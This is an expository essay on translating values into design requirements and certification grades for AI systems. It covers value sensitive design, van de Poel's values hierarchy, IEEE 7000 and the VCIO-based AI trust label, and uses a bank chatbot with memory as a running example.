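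Friedman and colleagues also ask designers to consider indirect stakeholders, people whom a system affects although they never use it. Designers of computerised medical records, for example, have often served the hospitals, insurers and doctors who use the records while neglecting patients' privacy. In one project, researchers fitted windowless offices with large screens that showed a live view of a nearby plaza. The office workers were the direct stakeholders, and the people crossing the plaza, who didn't know they were on screen, were the indirect ones. The team surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed 30. More women than men objected to the camera, whether the image went to a local office or to Tokyo.

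The screens were meant to improve well-being, but early results were mixed. Workers looked at the screen as often as at a real window, but when they looked for 30 seconds or more, the real window relieved more low-level stress. The researchers had to measure heart rates to learn this, because they could not have found it in any design document.

Almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder, so Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. For example, a customer may tell the bank's chatbot that her brother has gambled away his savings. If the chatbot stores this, it holds information about someone who has never used it and whom nobody has asked for consent.

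### From a value to a design requirement

Van de Poel's values hierarchy helps engineers work out what software should do to respect a value such as privacy. It has three levels: values, norms (general rules about what to do or avoid) and design requirements. The hierarchy is part of design for values, a family of methods that he, Jeroen van den Hoven and others at Delft have promoted and that includes value sensitive design.

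Van de Poel uses a henhouse to show how values lead to design requirements. Delft Design for Values (2018) recounts how he starts from animal welfare and derives the norm that hens should have enough living space. The design requirements then call for at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, and a height of at least 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area. Each level makes the one above it more specific and exists for the sake of that higher level, so the 40-centimetre requirement can be traced back to animal welfare.

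The steps are a matter of translation rather than logical deduction, according to IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on digital farming. Van de Poel sets two conditions for a good translation from value to norms: the norms must be an appropriate response to the value, and together they must be a sufficient one. Both conditions require judgement. Delft Design for Values raises the question of whether a different conception of animal welfare would have led to different norms, and treats the lack of a separate level for conceptions in van de Poel's diagram as a shortcoming.

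Suppose the vendor gives the bank's chatbot a memory so that customers don't have to explain the same problem twice. A privacy hierarchy with the extra level might look like this.

| Level | Content | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Which other values matter here |
| Conception | People determine what others learn about them | Whether privacy is a matter of control |
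| Norm | Customers decide what the chatbot stores about them | Whether customers will understand the choice |
| Norm | The bank uses stored details only to answer the customer | Whether to allow an exception for fraud checks |
| Norm | The chatbot stores nothing about people who haven't agreed | What to do about joint account holders |
| Requirement | Memory stays off until the customer turns it on | How often the chatbot may suggest turning it on |
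| Requirement | Customers can view and delete every item, and deleted items leave all backups within 30 days | Why 30 days rather than 7 |
| Requirement | Only the chatbot can read the store, and marketing staff have no access | Who may inspect it after a complaint |
| Requirement | In 1,000 test conversations that mention other people, the chatbot stores their details in at most five | Why five rather than none |

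The choice of conception largely determines the design, although it is easy to overlook. Two vendors could both fill in the hierarchy carefully and build different products because they define privacy differently. The table uses the definition by Friedman and colleagues, which treats privacy as a person's right to determine what information about them others may receive. A customer who ticks a box that lets the bank sell her chat history has exercised that right. Another well-known conception, Helen Nissenbaum's "contextual integrity", holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Customers tell a bank about a divorce to sort out a mortgage, so selling the story to advertisers could violate their privacy even if they ticked the box.

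The numbers need a different kind of judgement. The 30 days may reflect how long the vendor's equipment takes to clear the backups rather than what privacy requires, and the limit of five conversations in 1,000 may simply be the best the vendor can manage. Both are defensible if the vendor discloses this, but an assessor who checks only whether the chatbot meets them won't ask how they were chosen. Reading upward from requirements to values also exposes requirements that serve some other purpose. Encrypting the store, for example, keeps out intruders but gives customers no control over what the bank itself does with their data.

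Recording these judgements in the hierarchy lets a customer or an assessor dispute them, though it doesn't make them correct. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (Stiehle, Funke and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent systematic review that found only two studies on how to turn abstract values into concrete requirements. IEEE 7000, the engineering standard that grew out of value sensitive design, offers one procedure for doing this.

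### When values conflict

Memory makes the chatbot more helpful and less private. Suppose the vendor has two designs. Without memory, every returning customer has to explain her problem again, but a break-in exposes no one's history. With 90 days of memory on the bank's servers, only 20% have to do so, but a break-in could expose the histories of 50,000 people.

The vendor could make the trade-off by scoring each design on each value and adding up the weighted scores. To set the weights, it would have to decide how many repeated explanations are as bad as one exposed history, and nothing about the chatbot settles that number. The customers who save time may also be different from those whose secrets are exposed. Some designers avoid weights by ranking the values instead. Friedman and colleagues describe a notification service for office teams in which one member's wish for privacy always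 overrides the others' wish to know what that person is doing.

Thresholds set a minimum for each value, so that a gain in convenience can't make up for an unacceptable loss of privacy. If the bank requires that no more than 40% of returning customers start again and that a break-in exposes no more than 1,000 people, both designs fail. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, and they don't help to rank designs that all pass. Umbrello and van de Poel would use them only for some values. They treat the values that AI must respect, such as autonomy and preventing harm, mostly as constraints that any acceptable design has to meet, and the values that a product promotes, such as better health, as criteria to satisfy as far as possible.

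Redesign means looking for an option that eases the conflict. The vendor might keep each customer's history on that customer's phone. Perhaps 30% of customers would still have to start again, because they had changed phones or used a computer, but a single break-in would expose very few people. This design passes both thresholds. Friedman and colleagues recommend looking for such options and treating a conflict as a constraint on the design rather than a choice between two values. But redesign can shift the burden to other people, in this case customers without a smartphone.

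### Whose values count?

Value sensitive design has a weakness at its starting point. Friedman and colleagues define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, with examples including friendship, clean air and morning tea. In 2010 the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that the method doesn't say clearly whose values to include, and that it risks treating what people happen to value as what is right. In the Harris poll, for example, 88% of users wanted websites to ask for consent, but websites might still have had a duty to ask if only 12% had wanted it.

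Friedman and colleagues accept that facts about what people want don't by themselves settle what anyone ought to do. They give special weight to moral values and draw on several traditions in ethics, but they don't say which tradition should prevail when a majority wants something unfair. Brey (2009), who defends the idea that technology embeds values, classes value sensitive design as an approach within computer science rather than ethics. That seems right, so the moral authority has to come from outside value sensitive design.

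A related dispute concerns culture. Friedman and colleagues hold that people everywhere share certain values, though they express them differently. Inuit families in an igloo, for example, have conventions that protect some privacy without separate rooms. They make this empirical claim only about some values. The claim is easier to defend when a value is defined more abstractly, but it is then less useful to an engineer, who needs to know how people express the value in practice. *From value to norm sensitive design* develops this criticism with research in moral and cultural psychology, and argues that values alone can't guide design across cultures as designers expect.

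Alan Borning, a co-founder of the approach, conceded part of this in a 2012 paper with Michael Muller. They recommended that the approach leave open whether any values are universal, and they wanted researchers to say whose viewpoint a list of values reflects and to let participants speak more in their own voices. The Value Sensitive Design Lab now distinguishes between designers' values, stakeholders' values and the values a technology explicitly supports.

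Borning's work shows how this helps. His team built UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a city might develop over 20 years or more. The designers committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy. They let residents, planners and businesses each decide whether walkable streets or room for expansion mattered more, and choose their own indicators for judging a plan. This made the program technically harder to build, since simulating pedestrians needs a finer map than simulating cars. The designers' values still shaped the program, and a person who thinks experts should decide would reject their commitment to democracy, but would at least know that they had made it.

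According to *Bridging the Theory-Practice Gap*, Manders-Huits and others have argued that value sensitive design needs an ethical theory to complement it. Jacobs and Huldtgren recommend mid-level principles, which are specific enough to guide action but general enough for people with different moral theories to accept. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) tested ethical theories and found that they encourage different perspectives on the same technology. The paper concludes that designers should use several theories. This should help designers notice more values, but they will still have to decide what to do when the theories disagree.

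Van de Poel changes the definition so that something is valuable if there are good reasons to value it, whether or not anyone does. He applies this to a car in slides published by KNVI, the Dutch association of information professionals. A car's safety is a reason to respond positively to it, but its red color probably isn't, even for someone who loves red cars. This definition closes the gap between what people value and what is valuable. But people can still disagree about the reasons, and a company that certifies products has no special authority to settle that disagreement.

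Another response is to look for a fair way to decide. Because people hold different beliefs about value, Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, looks for principles that treat them fairly and command wide support. Legislation is one source of such principles. Stiehle and colleagues took values such as fairness and user choice from the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, and derived eight design strategies from it. One is to let users change default settings and apps. Values taken from a statute at least have a parliament's approval, but a law on market power won't help much with other problems, such as a customer's brother who gambles.

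Umbrello and van de Poel give the most practical advice for certification, which is to combine a list of values with stakeholder consultation. A fixed list can miss what matters in a particular setting. Stakeholders may not mention something important, and designers may not invite the right stakeholders. Using both methods won't prove the values are right, but each can catch some of the other's omissions.

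All these replies assume that designers can act on the answer. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company. She and her colleagues learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families, and drafted a letter against helping it. A senior executive's response was, in her words, basically "do your job", and the company hired an outside contractor for the work. Francine had identified the ethical problem and spoken up, as the methods recommend, but her managers' values prevailed because they had the power to decide.

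### What happens with language models

*LLM Use for Mental Health* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to chatbots. The researchers collected 112,698 social media posts that mentioned both a language model and a mental health condition. They used a language model to label what each post said about the chatbot's effects and which of 12 values from value sensitive design was at stake. People who wrote about ADHD or autism were often strongly positive and described practical help, while posts about schizophrenia and bipolar disorder were more negative. The researchers conclude that chatbots should suit particular conditions rather than treat all users alike.

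The result is a good reason to distrust a single score for "well-being". It is weaker evidence of how chatbots affect people, because people who post about their chatbot aren't typical users. The fixed list of 12 values also limits what the study could find.

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, studied system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a chatbot and that users usually can't see. They sorted the contents of published and leaked prompts by topic and surveyed 109 users. The users prioritized privacy and freedom from bias, and overwhelmingly wanted to know more about the prompts. They also wanted some control, though how much depended on the behaviour. With 109 respondents, the survey can't be taken to represent the public. It also reports what users prefer, so it is open to Manders-Huits's objection.

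System prompts also make van de Poel's worry about lost values more pressing, because a company can change a prompt by editing its text. On 9 July 2025 xAI deleted an instruction that its chatbot Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Three days later it added a similar one. An assessor who examined Grok's instructions on 10 July would have had an outdated account of its values by 12 July.

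A project on documentation shows how easily common practice becomes the standard. In *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) designed a template for describing language models. They examined 240 popular AI projects and identified 217 items of information, grouped into eight modules. They used how often existing projects reported each item to tell developers which items to fill in first and how many are enough. That makes the template realistic for busy engineers. But Yang and colleagues also found that developers report too little about risk and accountability, so a score based on frequency will tend to give information on those topics low weight.

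## How do engineers turn values into requirements?

IEEE 7000 is a standard procedure for identifying the values a planned system affects and turning them into requirements that engineers can implement and test. IEEE approved it in June 2021, and ISO and IEC adopted the same text as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, *Systems and software engineering* (2022). Like value sensitive design, it starts with what matters to the people a system affects. It adds ranked priorities, numbered requirements, risk analysis and a written record.

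The project began in 2016 as an offshoot of the IEEE effort that produced *Ethically Aligned Design*, a report of ethical principles for AI and other autonomous systems. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor of information systems in Vienna, wrote the first draft, starting from her textbook. Her article *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (Technology and Society, 2022) reports that 154 experts took part at some point and that the working group answered more than a thousand comments. She calls her own, fuller version of the method value-based engineering.

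Spiekermann and her colleagues also produced most of the published evidence for the method. Their best-documented case is an Austrian telemedicine start-up that planned to offer video calls with a general practitioner, who would refer patients to specialists recommended by other doctors. The researchers worked with its chief executive in 2018 and 2019 and followed an early draft of the standard.

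| Process | What the team does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations and context exploration | Describes the system, its setting and the people it affects | Concept of operations, context description, list of stakeholders |
| Ethical values elicitation and prioritization | Collects values from stakeholders and ranks them | Ranked groups of values |
| Ethical requirements definition | Turns each value into requirements | Ethical value requirements, listed in the value register |
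| Ethical risk-based design | Looks for threats to each requirement and counters them | Technical controls, policies and procedures |
| Transparency management | Records and shares the decisions throughout | An up-to-date value register |

### Describing the system and its setting

The concept of operations outlines what the system will do, for whom and with which partners. In value-based engineering, the team also has to imagine that the system succeeds. *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering* (Spiekermann, Winkler and Bednar, 2019) assumes that the start-up's referrals would bring recommended specialists 30 to 40% of their business. At that scale, doctors have a reason to trade favours, which they wouldn't have if the service sent them only two patients a year.

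The team also works out how much control it has over its suppliers. The start-up could audit its cloud provider, but the video-chat companies offered only standard contracts, so the researchers rated the start-up's control over the video consultations as low. The vendor of the bank's chatbot has similarly little control over the language model it licenses.

This process works best when the team knows where people will use the system. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard gives a chatbot for medical advice as a suitable case and a computer chip with many possible uses as a poor one. The chatbot's vendor could therefore apply the standard more easily than the company that trained the underlying model.

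### Three moral theories as prompts

Manders-Huits had criticised value sensitive design for lacking an ethical theory. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) responds by using three theories as sources of questions. Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences, so participants list the good and bad effects the system could have on everyone it affects. Virtue ethics is about character, so they ask how years of use might change people. Kant's duty ethics is about principles one could want everybody to follow, so they ask which of the affected values they would want a universal law to protect. If the system is meant for a region with its own ethical tradition, the team adds a fourth question from that tradition. The theories can disagree at this stage because they are only used to produce ideas.

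The start-up's business plan had named 12 values, including efficiency, convenience and privacy. Eighteen teams of students then answered the three questions, imagining themselves as patients, doctors and others with a stake in the service. Spiekermann and Winkler counted 467 possible effects on values in the teams' answers, 253 good and 214 bad. They reduced these to 93 distinct values and sorted the most prominent into 14 groups. The most original ideas came from the question about character. For example, doctors who rate each other might become competitive and dishonest, and patients who can see a doctor within minutes might become less patient or find it easier to lie for a sick note.

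The method calls for representatives of the people affected, but students stood in for them. The case therefore shows what the questions can draw out of students, which may differ from what doctors and patients care about. The totals also depend on how the analysts sort the answers. For the same start-up, *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann, 2021) gives 13 groups, with 54 distinct harms and 63 benefits.

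### What the method takes from Scheler

The method's vocabulary comes from Max Scheler, a German philosopher of the early twentieth century. In his "material value ethics", values exist independently of anyone's opinion, and people become aware of them through feelings of attraction or repulsion. On this view, privacy remains valuable even if a chief executive thinks it is outdated.

Value-based engineering uses four of Scheler's ideas, which are easiest to see in the start-up's case:

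- A core value is central to the system, as equality was for the chief executive.
- A value quality is a particular way in which the core value shows itself, such as the same care for uninsured patients. IEEE 7000 calls this a value demonstrator.
- A value disposition is a feature that makes the quality possible, such as a screen that hides a patient's insurance status from the doctor.
- The value bearer is the thing that carries the value, in this case the telemedicine service.

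Engineers can only build a service that tends to provide equal care. Whether patients receive equal care depends on what happens when they use the service. Van de Poel makes a similar distinction between embodied and realised values.

Scheler also thought that values have a natural order, in which higher values last longer, satisfy people more deeply and depend less on other values. On this basis, Spiekermann and Winkler place respect among doctors above efficiency, because one can always ask what efficiency is good for. This order is harder to accept than the vocabulary. A patient with chest pain has good reason to want speed, and people who feel differently about values have no obvious way to settle which is higher. But a team can use the four terms without accepting the order, which isn't among the standard's criteria for ranking values.

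### Who ranks the values

Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the groups of values together. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) quotes the standard's seven criteria for the ranking. Stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society, and the organisation shouldn't treat people merely as a means. Its leaders should be able to accept personal responsibility for the ranking. The other four criteria concern the organisation's own principles, its business mission, the environment and existing ethical guidelines.

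The researchers laid out the start-up's 14 groups of values on a table, and the chief executive ranked them. The researchers recommended putting knowledge first, which would have made the service a place where doctors advise each other on difficult cases. He preferred equality, which meant a simple help desk that would get any patient to a good specialist. Empathy, fairness and efficiency ended up at the bottom. The researchers then moved privacy above trust because of European data-protection law, and drafted a policy statement for him to sign.

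His choice affected both the slogan and the engineering. Doctors who advise each other need to store and share a lot of patient data, whereas a help desk can keep very little. The same 14 groups could have led to two very different products, depending on which he preferred.

The team can also decide to build nothing. Spiekermann and Winkler treat this option as a required part of the method, for cases where the likely harm outweighs the good.

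### From requirements to controls

Before writing requirements, analysts use the law and the philosophical literature to fill the gaps in each group. For example, the students had linked privacy to control over data, security and anonymity, but the law also includes a right to move one's data elsewhere. Analysts then write at least one ethical value requirement for each value quality, which can be technical or organisational. All five sample requirements for equality were organisational. A database of specialists does little for equality if they won't treat poor patients at an affordable price, and software can't make them do so.

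For each technical requirement, the team identifies what could prevent the system from meeting it and adds a control against every realistic threat. If a failure could break the law or endanger someone's life or health, the team also rates the possible damage, chooses stronger controls to match and records the remaining risk. The start-up's researchers recommended this more thorough analysis for privacy because the service would handle health data.

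The value register links all these steps through a numbering system. Part of the register for the bank chatbot's memory might look like this.

| Number | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Core value | Privacy |
| 1.1 | Value quality | Informed consent |
| 1.1.1 | Ethical value requirement | At least 90 of 100 customers can say what the chatbot will store before they turn memory on |
| 1.1.1.a | Threat | Customers press "yes" without reading |
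| 1.1.1.b | Control | A two-sentence notice, with "yes" and "no" buttons of equal size |
| – | Sign-off | The product manager's name and the date |

Van de Poel's values hierarchy also leads from a value to a design requirement, but the register adds what might go wrong and who accepted the risk. Spiekermann and Winkler want it to include the stakeholders' disagreements and the signatures of the executives and engineers responsible. They think people take more care when they have to sign, and point out that Volkswagen needed months to find out who had decided to build its misleading emissions software. Their view is plausible, but they offer no test of whether signatures change decisions.

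### Did it improve the product?

The start-up's chief executive received the researchers' warnings a year into the project and didn't want to hear that rivalry among doctors could undermine his idea. He spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations, which refused to cooperate, and then gave up ranking specialists altogether. The biggest change to the product therefore came from the associations' refusal, not the method. But the students had seen that the service would fail without the medical profession's support, so the exercise did identify the most important problem. A single case can't show how often such warnings are right.

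Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, compared the three moral questions with ordinary product planning. They had 71 students plan a bicycle-courier app, a smart teddy bear or the telemedicine service. The students first drew up a conventional product roadmap based on new technology, competitors and customers' needs, then answered the moral questions about the same product.

| Average per participant or team | Roadmap | Moral questions |
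|---|---|---|
| Harmful effects identified | 0 | 10.0 |
| Ideas involving a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Kinds of value covered, such as social or economic | 2.1 | 4.3 |

The second column counts only new ideas, so students got no credit for repeating themselves. The comparison still favors the moral questions, because they are directly about harms, whereas a roadmap is a plan for features. A roadmap exercise with the added instruction "list what could go wrong" would have been a stronger comparison. The students also answered the moral questions second, after six hours of ethics teaching and with more time to think about the product. The study is good evidence that teams overlook harms when nobody asks about them, but much weaker evidence that they need moral philosophy to find them. It also doesn't show that the extra ideas lead to better products.

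### The argument over fixed lists

Many organisations start from a list of values instead. Spiekermann cites a review of 84 such lists, in which the five most widely accepted values were transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, accountability and privacy. She would be glad if engineers took these five seriously, but she has two objections to starting from them.

First, short lists leave out values that matter for a particular product. In 2017, when a user said "I am so sad", Amazon's Alexa in the United States replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle her, while the assistant from the Russian company Yandex replied that nobody had said life was fun. Alexa's answer promotes compassion and Yandex's promotes toughness. Either answer could influence children who grow up with the device, but neither value is among the five.

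Her second objection is that a list steers people's attention. Students in Vienna studied a system for tracking older customers in a fashion shop. One group read a list of values that included privacy, then named privacy as the main ethical issue. Another group had no list but visited the shop and talked to customers. This group found that customers cared most about help, such as reaching a sales assistant quickly, and minded less about privacy if they got help in return. Spiekermann blames the list for the difference, but the visit could explain it just as well, so a fair test would have sent both groups to the shop.

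Her first objection is the stronger one and applies to any certificate whose topics are fixed in advance. For example, a chatbot could meet all four sets of CertifAIEd criteria and still humiliate every customer who asks about an unpaid debt.

The best argument for a common list of values is that buyers need one to compare products. Suppose one vendor ranks helpfulness first, another ranks privacy first, and each meets its own requirements. The bank still can't tell which chatbot protects privacy better, because the vendors have defined and measured privacy differently. A common list also stops a company from pushing an inconvenient value to the bottom. Open questions, like lists, can lead people to overlook values. Only 1.1% of the value ideas in the students' answers to the moral questions concerned the environment, which a checklist could easily have included.

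Spiekermann's method brings lists back later. After hearing from stakeholders, the team checks its ranking against laws, human rights agreements and ethical guidelines, and in the fashion shop she expects this to put privacy back ahead of help. IEEE 7000 also has an annex of typical ethical values. Her argument is therefore mainly about when to use a list, and it works well for a team designing one product. A certifier has to treat many products alike, so it needs a common minimum. It can then add whatever stakeholders raise about a particular product, but buyers could compare products only on the minimum.

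### Cost, speed and the missing threshold

Value-based engineering takes time and money. It needs a specialist who understands both ethics and engineering, stakeholders who may expect payment, and a lot of documentation. Sorting the students' answers alone took several days, and the start-up had a budget for only five people. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform that also tried the method, told Spiekermann that it would change 80 to 85% of how one designs a system and that he would definitely use it again.

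Dependence on suppliers adds to the cost. Spiekermann and Winkler report that developers now write less than 30% of a product's software from scratch and assemble the rest from existing components, often without being able to inspect them. A company that takes the method seriously may have to give up a convenient supplier or build the component itself.

The method also fits poorly with agile development, in which teams release small changes every few weeks and plan as they go. Spiekermann and Winkler accept that some "backpedaling" is necessary. *Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering*, by Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer, offers a lighter version. Agile teams usually describe a feature in a user story, a sentence or two that says who wants it and why. The lighter version adds the values the feature promotes and those it reduces. For the bank, a story might read: "As a customer,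 I want the chatbot to remember my last problem so that I don't have to explain it again, accepting that this reduces my privacy."

A busy team could write that in a minute. To keep the method light, Zimmermann and colleagues left out parts of the standard and made others optional. In one of their techniques, developers start by picking two or three values from the standard's annex, which Spiekermann warns against. They have tried the method only on two of their own projects and in a half-day workshop about an imaginary delivery service, so it is too early to say whether the method changes what teams build.

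The user story also doesn't specify how much privacy the customer should have to give up. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend testable thresholds for ethical value requirements, but the company sets them, ideally in agreement with its stakeholders. In the sample register, the vendor could have written 60 customers instead of 90 and still followed the procedure. Spiekermann doesn't think ethical success can be measured precisely, and asks how one would measure whether a platform promotes knowledge. A design team can keep improving its product despite that uncertainty, but a certifier has to decide whether the product passes.

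### What conformity would prove

If an independent body certified that the chatbot's vendor had followed IEEE 7000, the bank would know that the vendor had studied the setting, consulted stakeholders, ranked their values and traced them into the design, but not whether the ranking was defensible or the chatbot was any good. ISO/IEC/IEEE warn that using the standard "cannot guarantee that the system as designed and subsequently built is ethical". The standard doesn't prescribe what is ethical, and the result depends on the moral abilities and choices of the people who apply it.

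Spiekermann and Winkler go further, arguing that engineers can demonstrate that a system is ethical through their verifiable effort to make it so, with the value register as "objective proof" of their intent. But proof of the engineers' intent is evidence of what van de Poel calls intended values, not of the values embodied in the product. A vendor could also easily fake this proof by writing the register after finishing the product, so an assessor would need to see dated drafts and talk to the stakeholders who supposedly took part.

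The register is more useful as a guide to testing. An assessor could take requirement 1.1.1, recruit 100 customers and count how many can say what the chatbot will store. This would provide evidence about the chatbot itself, although the vendor chose the threshold for passing. The bank should therefore ask to see the register as well as the certificate, and check which values the vendor ranked last and how low it set the thresholds.

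## How is a value turned into a grade on a label?

Because each company that follows IEEE 7000 sets its own thresholds, buyers can't use them to compare products. A graded label allows comparison because every vendor answers the same questions and the answers are graded on one scale. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) wrote detailed rules for such a label in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, also known as VDE SPEC 90012. VDE is the German association for electrical engineering and information technology.

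The label gives an AI product separate grades, from A to G, for transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. OECD's *AI Trust Standard & Label*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, describes the letters as deliberately modelled on the energy label on household appliances. Because the grades are separate, a buyer can see that a product has poor reliability even if its privacy is good. Each grade combines up to 12 answers, and how they are combined affects the result more than a buyer would expect.

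### Values, criteria, indicators, observables

VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables, the four levels of the method. The AI Ethics Impact Group introduced it in *From Principles to Practice* (2020), a report by philosophers, engineers and social scientists led by VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. A value is a general concern, such as transparency. Criteria define what counts as fulfilling or violating it. People usually can't see directly whether a product meets a criterion, so they look for signs, called indicators. In the specification, each indicator is a question, and the observables are the possible answers, each with a grade.

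Unlike van de Poel's values hierarchy, VCIO also leads back up, from the checks to a verdict on the value.

The group uses the example of a lake to show where judgement is needed. Everyone wants good water quality, but people who drink from the lake want little phosphate in it, and people who fish there want more, because the fish need it. A chemist can measure the phosphate precisely without learning how much is good. The group therefore concedes that people can't deduce one level from the level above it and have to negotiate each step. Hauschke and Hildebrandt quote this admission in the specification.

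So it matters who negotiated. The specification lists 17 experts as members of the project group. Ten of them worked for BASF, Siemens, SAP or TÜV SÜD, and none worked for a consumer organisation. VDE's procedure for such documents doesn't require all stakeholders to take part, and VDE didn't publish a draft beforehand.

The values on the label were chosen partly by how often they appear in sets of AI principles. *Operationalising Trust* (Hallensleben, 2023), a set of slides by the project's leader, shows a comparison of 21 such sets. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appear in 17 of them. Human autonomy appears in seven, and the label doesn't give it a separate letter grade.

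### One question and its answers

Transparency has four criteria: documentation of the data sets, documentation of how the system operates, intelligibility, and access for outsiders. The first criterion has two indicators, one of which is the question "Is the data's origin documented?" The table shows what each answer would mean for the past customer conversations that the vendor used to tune the bank's chatbot.

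| Grade | Answer in the specification | What the vendor might have |
|---|---|---|
| A | Structured datasheets with details of who collected the data, how, and how they handled it | A completed form that names the bank, the dates and the person who removed customers' names |
| B | Structured datasheets with some details missing | The same form, with nothing about who removed the names |
| C | Some of these details, without structured datasheets | Scattered emails between the vendor and the bank |
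| D | Only general information about the origin | One line: "customer service conversations, 2023–2025" |
| E, F | No answer at these levels | – |
| G | No | No record at all |

Two assessors would probably choose the same row, which is hard to achieve for a value as vague as transparency. But the question covers only records, so a vendor that carefully documents a poor data set gets an A.

The same is true of much of the specification, which has 53 indicators under 15 criteria. None of the ten reliability indicators requires an error rate. On the indicator for quality of development, a product gets an A if its metrics are documented and justified and its live tests cover the intended conditions and foreseeable situations beyond them, regardless of the results. A chatbot that gets every fifth fee wrong could therefore get an A for reliability if its vendor monitors it well and documents everything.

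### From answers to a letter

Each grade has a penalty score: A is 0, B is 1, and so on down to G, which is 6. For most questions, which Hauschke and Hildebrandt call score indicators, the assessor takes the average and rounds it:

**criterion score = round((s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n)**

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the answers and n is the number of indicators that apply. The assessor averages and rounds the criterion scores in the same way to get a score for the value, then turns that score back into a letter.

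Hauschke and Hildebrandt work through a case in which a criterion has one A and one B. An A scores 0 and a B scores 1, so the average is 0.5, which rounds to 1 and gives the criterion a B. The chatbot would get this grade if it had an A for recording where its data came from and a B for analysing the data's characteristics, such as possible bias.

Some indicators follow special rules:

- A **negative anchor** is a necessary condition. If the answer is G, the whole criterion gets a G. Any better answer goes into the average as usual.
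- A **positive anchor** is a sufficient condition. If the answer is A, the whole criterion gets an A, whatever the other answers are.
- A **skippable** indicator drops out if it doesn't apply to the product, and n becomes smaller.

When the parts of a product earn different answers to a question, the worst answer counts. The chatbot's vendor, for example, has excellent datasheets for its own conversations but may have no record of where the licensed language model's training text came from. If it has no record, the answer on data origin falls from A to G.

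Because the vendor doesn't know the origin of nearly all the text behind its product, the criterion's average is now (6 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3.5, which rounds to 4, an E. Suppose the other three transparency criteria each score B. Before the change, transparency scored (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1, a B. Now it scores (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.75, which rounds to 2, a C, one letter lower.

A negative anchor seems designed for this situation, and Hallensleben's slides use the data-origin question as their example of one. It would pull the criterion down to G. But the specification has no anchors above the level of indicators, so the six points would go into the next average as usual, giving (6 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25, still a C. The published tables also don't mark this question, or any other, as a negative anchor.

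| Rule | Documentation of data sets | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Averages, as in the specification | E | C |
| Averages, with data origin as a negative anchor | G | C |
| The worst answer sets the grade | G | G |

The rounding rule is also ambiguous. Hauschke and Hildebrandt write that scores "are rounded to the next integer". Most readers will take this to mean the nearest integer, but an assessor who read it as always rounding up would turn 2.25 into 3 and give the chatbot a D.

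### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

An average lets good answers compensate for bad ones, just as a B in one maths test offsets a D in another. The AI Ethics Impact Group advised against averaging in 2020. It thought ethics was more like water quality, which is rated by minimum requirements, so too much phosphate lowers the rating however good the salt level is. If a company checks its system for bias and then does nothing about what it finds, no amount of checking makes up for the missing action.

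Two years later Hauschke and Hildebrandt adopted averages without discussing the group's objection. The effect is clearest for privacy, where a vendor that breaks the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, can still get a C on its label. Privacy has three criteria, and the first is a single yes-or-no question about whether the organisation complies with the GDPR. A yes gets an A, which counts as 0, and a no gets a G, which counts as 6. If the vendor gets an A on the other two criteria, its average is (6 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 2, which is a C.

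Positive anchors take compensation further by letting one good rating decide the grade for a whole criterion. The tables mark only one, for how anonymous the data is. If a vendor can show good grounds for saying that its data set contains no personal data, it gets an A for the whole criterion on protecting personal data, even if the system has no defences against people who try to extract information from it. This makes sense as long as there is no personal data to extract. But a chatbot with a memory collects personal details from its first day in use, so the grade would be wrong unless the assessor counted the memory as part of the data.

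There is still a case for averages. Under a strict minimum, a vendor that doesn't know in detail where its electronic waste goes would get a G for fairness, however thoroughly it had dealt with discrimination. Many vendors might then get the same G, and buyers couldn't use the label to compare them. The group also noted that minimum requirements give a company little reason to improve one answer if the letter won't change, and suggested adding a plus sign for products with several answers better than the letter requires.

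A better compromise would be to choose a few essential questions, such as compliance with the GDPR, and let a failure on any of them limit the grade for the whole value. Negative anchors come close to this, but they would have to limit the grade for the value as well as the criterion, and someone would have to designate some.

### Equal weights

Hauschke and Hildebrandt justify the plain average of criteria by stating that they "all have the same significance". However, this average makes a question's weight depend on how many other questions share its criterion. If no indicator drops out, and ignoring rounding, the weights are as follows.

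| Question | Value | Share of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Does the organisation comply with the GDPR? | Privacy | 33% |
| Is there a strategy for when the system fails? | Reliability | 25% |
| Is the data's origin documented? | Transparency | 13% |
| Do the data centres run on renewable energy? | Fairness | 11% |
| Is the system robust when conditions change? | Reliability | 6% |
| Has anyone analysed the data for harmful bias? | Fairness | 5% |

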